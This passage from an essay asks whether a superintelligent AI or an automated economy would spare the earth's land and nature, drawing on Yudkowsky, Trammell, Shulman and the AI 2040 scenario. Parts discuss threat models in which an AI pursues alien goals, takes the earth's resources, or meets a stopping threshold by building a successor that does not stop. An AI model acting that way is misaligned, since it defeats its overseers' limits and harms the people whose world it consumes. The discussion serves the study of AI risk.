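πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where r is the earth's radius and d its distance from the sun. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for the earth. Bernard Arnault, who owns much of the luxury group LVMH, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same fraction of that is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because it is a tiny part of his fortune.

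Yudkowsky uses the comparison to make a narrow claim, that Arnault's fortune does not make him want any particular thing, even though he could easily spend $77 on something he did want. Even if he spent money at random, he would run out after about two billion purchases of that size, and saving the earth would probably not be among them. Trade does not help either, because people would have to offer the AI something worth more to it than the sunlight, and the AI would have to be unable to get that thing elsewhere using fewer resources.

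Yudkowsky also doesn't expect AI systems to stop once they have enough, because companies train them to persist at hard problems and would replace one that settled for little. Even an unambitious AI might find it easiest to build an ambitious one to do its work. This is a problem for O'Neill and colleagues' proposal that AI should meet several thresholds and then stop, since an AI can meet a threshold by making something that doesn't stop.

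One reply is that a machine civilization will perhaps spare the earth, just as people set aside national parks that they could mine or build on. Governments protect nearly a fifth of the world's land, while the earth has only about 0.2 percent of the mass of all the planets, so machines would be giving up a much smaller share of what they could use.

The percentages make the analogy look stronger than it is. People put most of their parks on cheap land and keep them partly for their own pleasure, whereas an AI that was curious about the earth might be satisfied with a detailed simulation of it. The earth also has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted metal and rock would give up much more by sparing it than the earth's share of sunlight implies.

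Still, the small share of energy needed to spare nature matters if the AI cares about nature at all. In surveys, people would pay an average of 0.43 percent of their income for an environmental improvement. In a solar-system economy, the same share of an AI's energy would be more than nine million times the sunlight that reaches the earth. Natural land could therefore survive in such an economy even if the AI's preference for it were far too weak to protect it today.

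Sparing the earth is a small sacrifice only for an owner who already controls the whole sun, though. The first robots will have only the earth, so leaving it alone would mean giving up nearly everything, and leaving a third of its land alone would still mean giving up a great deal. An AI with a weak wish to preserve forests might clear them during those years, and have enough other resources to spare them only after they were gone.

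### What a wish to preserve might do

*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that things might still turn out badly even if an AI wants to preserve what it finds. Its main objection is that AI systems will probably acquire strange desires unlike ours. The second is that people, the best-known example of beings who want to preserve nature, do so very unevenly. They campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out unnoticed, and many would happily lose the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

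Some animals do things that people would change if they could. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way through the flesh. One question in the supplement is whether people with unlimited technology would keep the flies exactly as they are or alter them to cause less pain. An AI might likewise preserve humanity but remove whatever it disliked about people, such as their loneliness or music.

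The argument about people also applies to land. Someone who loves an ancient wood wants that particular wood, while someone who values wildlife may want more of it than the wood contains. Shulman mentions that technology could help living things grow where they are now scarce, by pumping nutrients up to the ocean surface or bringing desalinated water to the Sahara. An AI that valued the quantity of life might do both and believe it was serving nature, even though new vegetation would replace the desert and its species.

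People disagree about what is worth preserving in nature. Those who care most about the suffering of wild animals may see an untouched forest as a place full of misery that we ought to relieve. An instruction to preserve nature could therefore mean preserving the particular things that exist now, the species, or the welfare of the animals. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic goes some way towards the first reading by asking for care not to casually remake things. Current AI systems might well follow that wording, but nobody knows whether much more capable ones would still do so.

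### Whose wishes would count

Humans could also keep control of AI and still lose most of their influence over land, if most spending served other ends. In the interview with Patel, Phil Trammell divides the economy into things that people want from other people, such as a ballet, and everything else, which machines can make. If people soon have all the machine-made goods they want, extra machines add little value, and most spending may go to the ballet even while factories cover the planet. In computing, for example, the number of transistors has multiplied more than a trillionfold, yet according to Patel, the economist Chad Jones found that computing's share of the economy was falling. But machines may also keep producing new things to want, as in Trammell's example of medieval Mongolia, and his central forecast is that spending on human services will stay a small share of the total.

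Robots can't make another old forest, just as they can't make more of the ballet, so if people care less and less about having one more robot, the forest becomes worth more robots even if people love it no more than before. But the forest also has to be worth more than the solar panels that could replace it, whereas the ballet can survive on a negligible share of spending because nobody needs its dancers for anything else.

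Some owners may never feel they have enough capital. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg could take Meta's profits and spend them, but mostly lets the company use them to build data centres. Trammell infers that if one person soon has enough machines and another always wants more, the second saves more and eventually owns most of the wealth. What the economy produces then depends mainly on what that person wants.

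Binder's growth rates show how fast this could happen. An automated economy that reinvested everything would double about once a year, while one that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes that grow at these rates. One reinvests everything, and the other spends half on living well and keeping land wild. After five years, the first would be about four times as rich as the second.

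| Years | Growth of the fortune that reinvests everything | Growth of the fortune that reinvests half | Share owned by the one who reinvests everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 94% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4,096 | 99.6% |

After ten years, the owner who loves wild land is 64 times richer but can still be outbid for almost any piece of it. In this example, natural land is safest if that owner bought it early and never sells. A similar gap could open between countries or companies, and Binder expects those that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to stay competitive.

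Imas doubts that people like this will dominate. He points out that most of the great industrialists eventually gave their money away or spent it on libraries, because they also wanted admiration. He adds that if capital became so plentiful that it earned little, the rich would have less reason to save. Patel answers that the industrialists gave their money away because they were dying. Trammell agrees that such owners have always existed, and says they failed to take over because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. An owner who lived for centuries, or an AI, would not have to pass the money on to heirs or foundations.

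People could use up nature for reasons other than greed. Trammell mentions those who want wealth for political or religious influence and have to keep up with their rivals, and utilitarians who might want to use the energy of whole stars to create as many happy minds as possible. That well-meant goal could lead utilitarians to clear the last forest. Imas sees no reason to expect AI systems that own property and act for themselves to prefer dealing with humans, and there is no more reason to expect them to want to preserve old trees.

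### Competition, ownership and rules

Hanson's conclusion depends more on competition than on technology. Better tools and cheap labour make a forest usable, but a single owner with no rivals could still leave it alone, and rivals make that harder to do. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, industry would move to a neighbouring state, and if the United States and China both refused them, some other country would allow them.

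Shulman expects that a country such as the United Arab Emirates would allow construction that the United States forbade if doing so could multiply its income a hundredfold. He expects that other countries would then relax their own rules for fear of falling behind militarily as well as economically. This makes AI different from nuclear power, which many countries could restrict without losing much because it offered only somewhat cheaper electricity.

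Countries can compete for industry without competing over every hectare, though. While a haven had room for more industry, its neighbours could keep their forests and buy its goods. But it would fill up quickly, and growth would then have to spread elsewhere. Panels covering the whole of the Emirates would supply about 3 terawatts at the world's average yield, less than a fifth of today's global energy use. The next place to build might be the sea. Most of the sunlight that reaches the earth falls on oceans and Antarctica, and most of the ocean lies outside any country's control, so there would be no owner or legislature to block construction.

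The arguments about sunlight and saving, like Trammell's forecast, depend on who owns the wealth. An AI that owns the solar system will spare the earth if it wants the earth to exist strongly enough, and how strongly it must want this depends on how rich it is. *AI 2040* assumes that ordinary people get a large share of the wealth through a dividend, which Alexander says would rise from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend would give their wishes some influence, but it would not protect the land by itself. At an income elasticity of 0.59, a 200-fold rise in income produces only a 23-fold rise in willingness to pay, and rent on land might rise much more.

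The preserves in *AI 2040* therefore depend on every country with robots obeying the zoning rules, even when building outside the zones would be profitable. Heat needs a separate rule because it crosses borders regardless of zoning. Shulman suggests that governments might divide up quotas for releasing it, perhaps by population. A worldwide limit of 200 terawatts of new heat, for example, would allow each of eight billion people 25 kilowatts, about eleven times today's average energy use per person. The total would add only a tenth as much heat as doubling carbon dioxide.

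Such agreements have rarely lasted as long as a forest needs protection. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran for barely two years, by Alexander's count. He thinks the agreement in *AI 2040* would probably collapse if it ran for fifty years without achieving its purpose. In the scenario, governments achieve that purpose within about a decade, by which time trees that were saplings when the zones were drawn would still be young. Around 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy.
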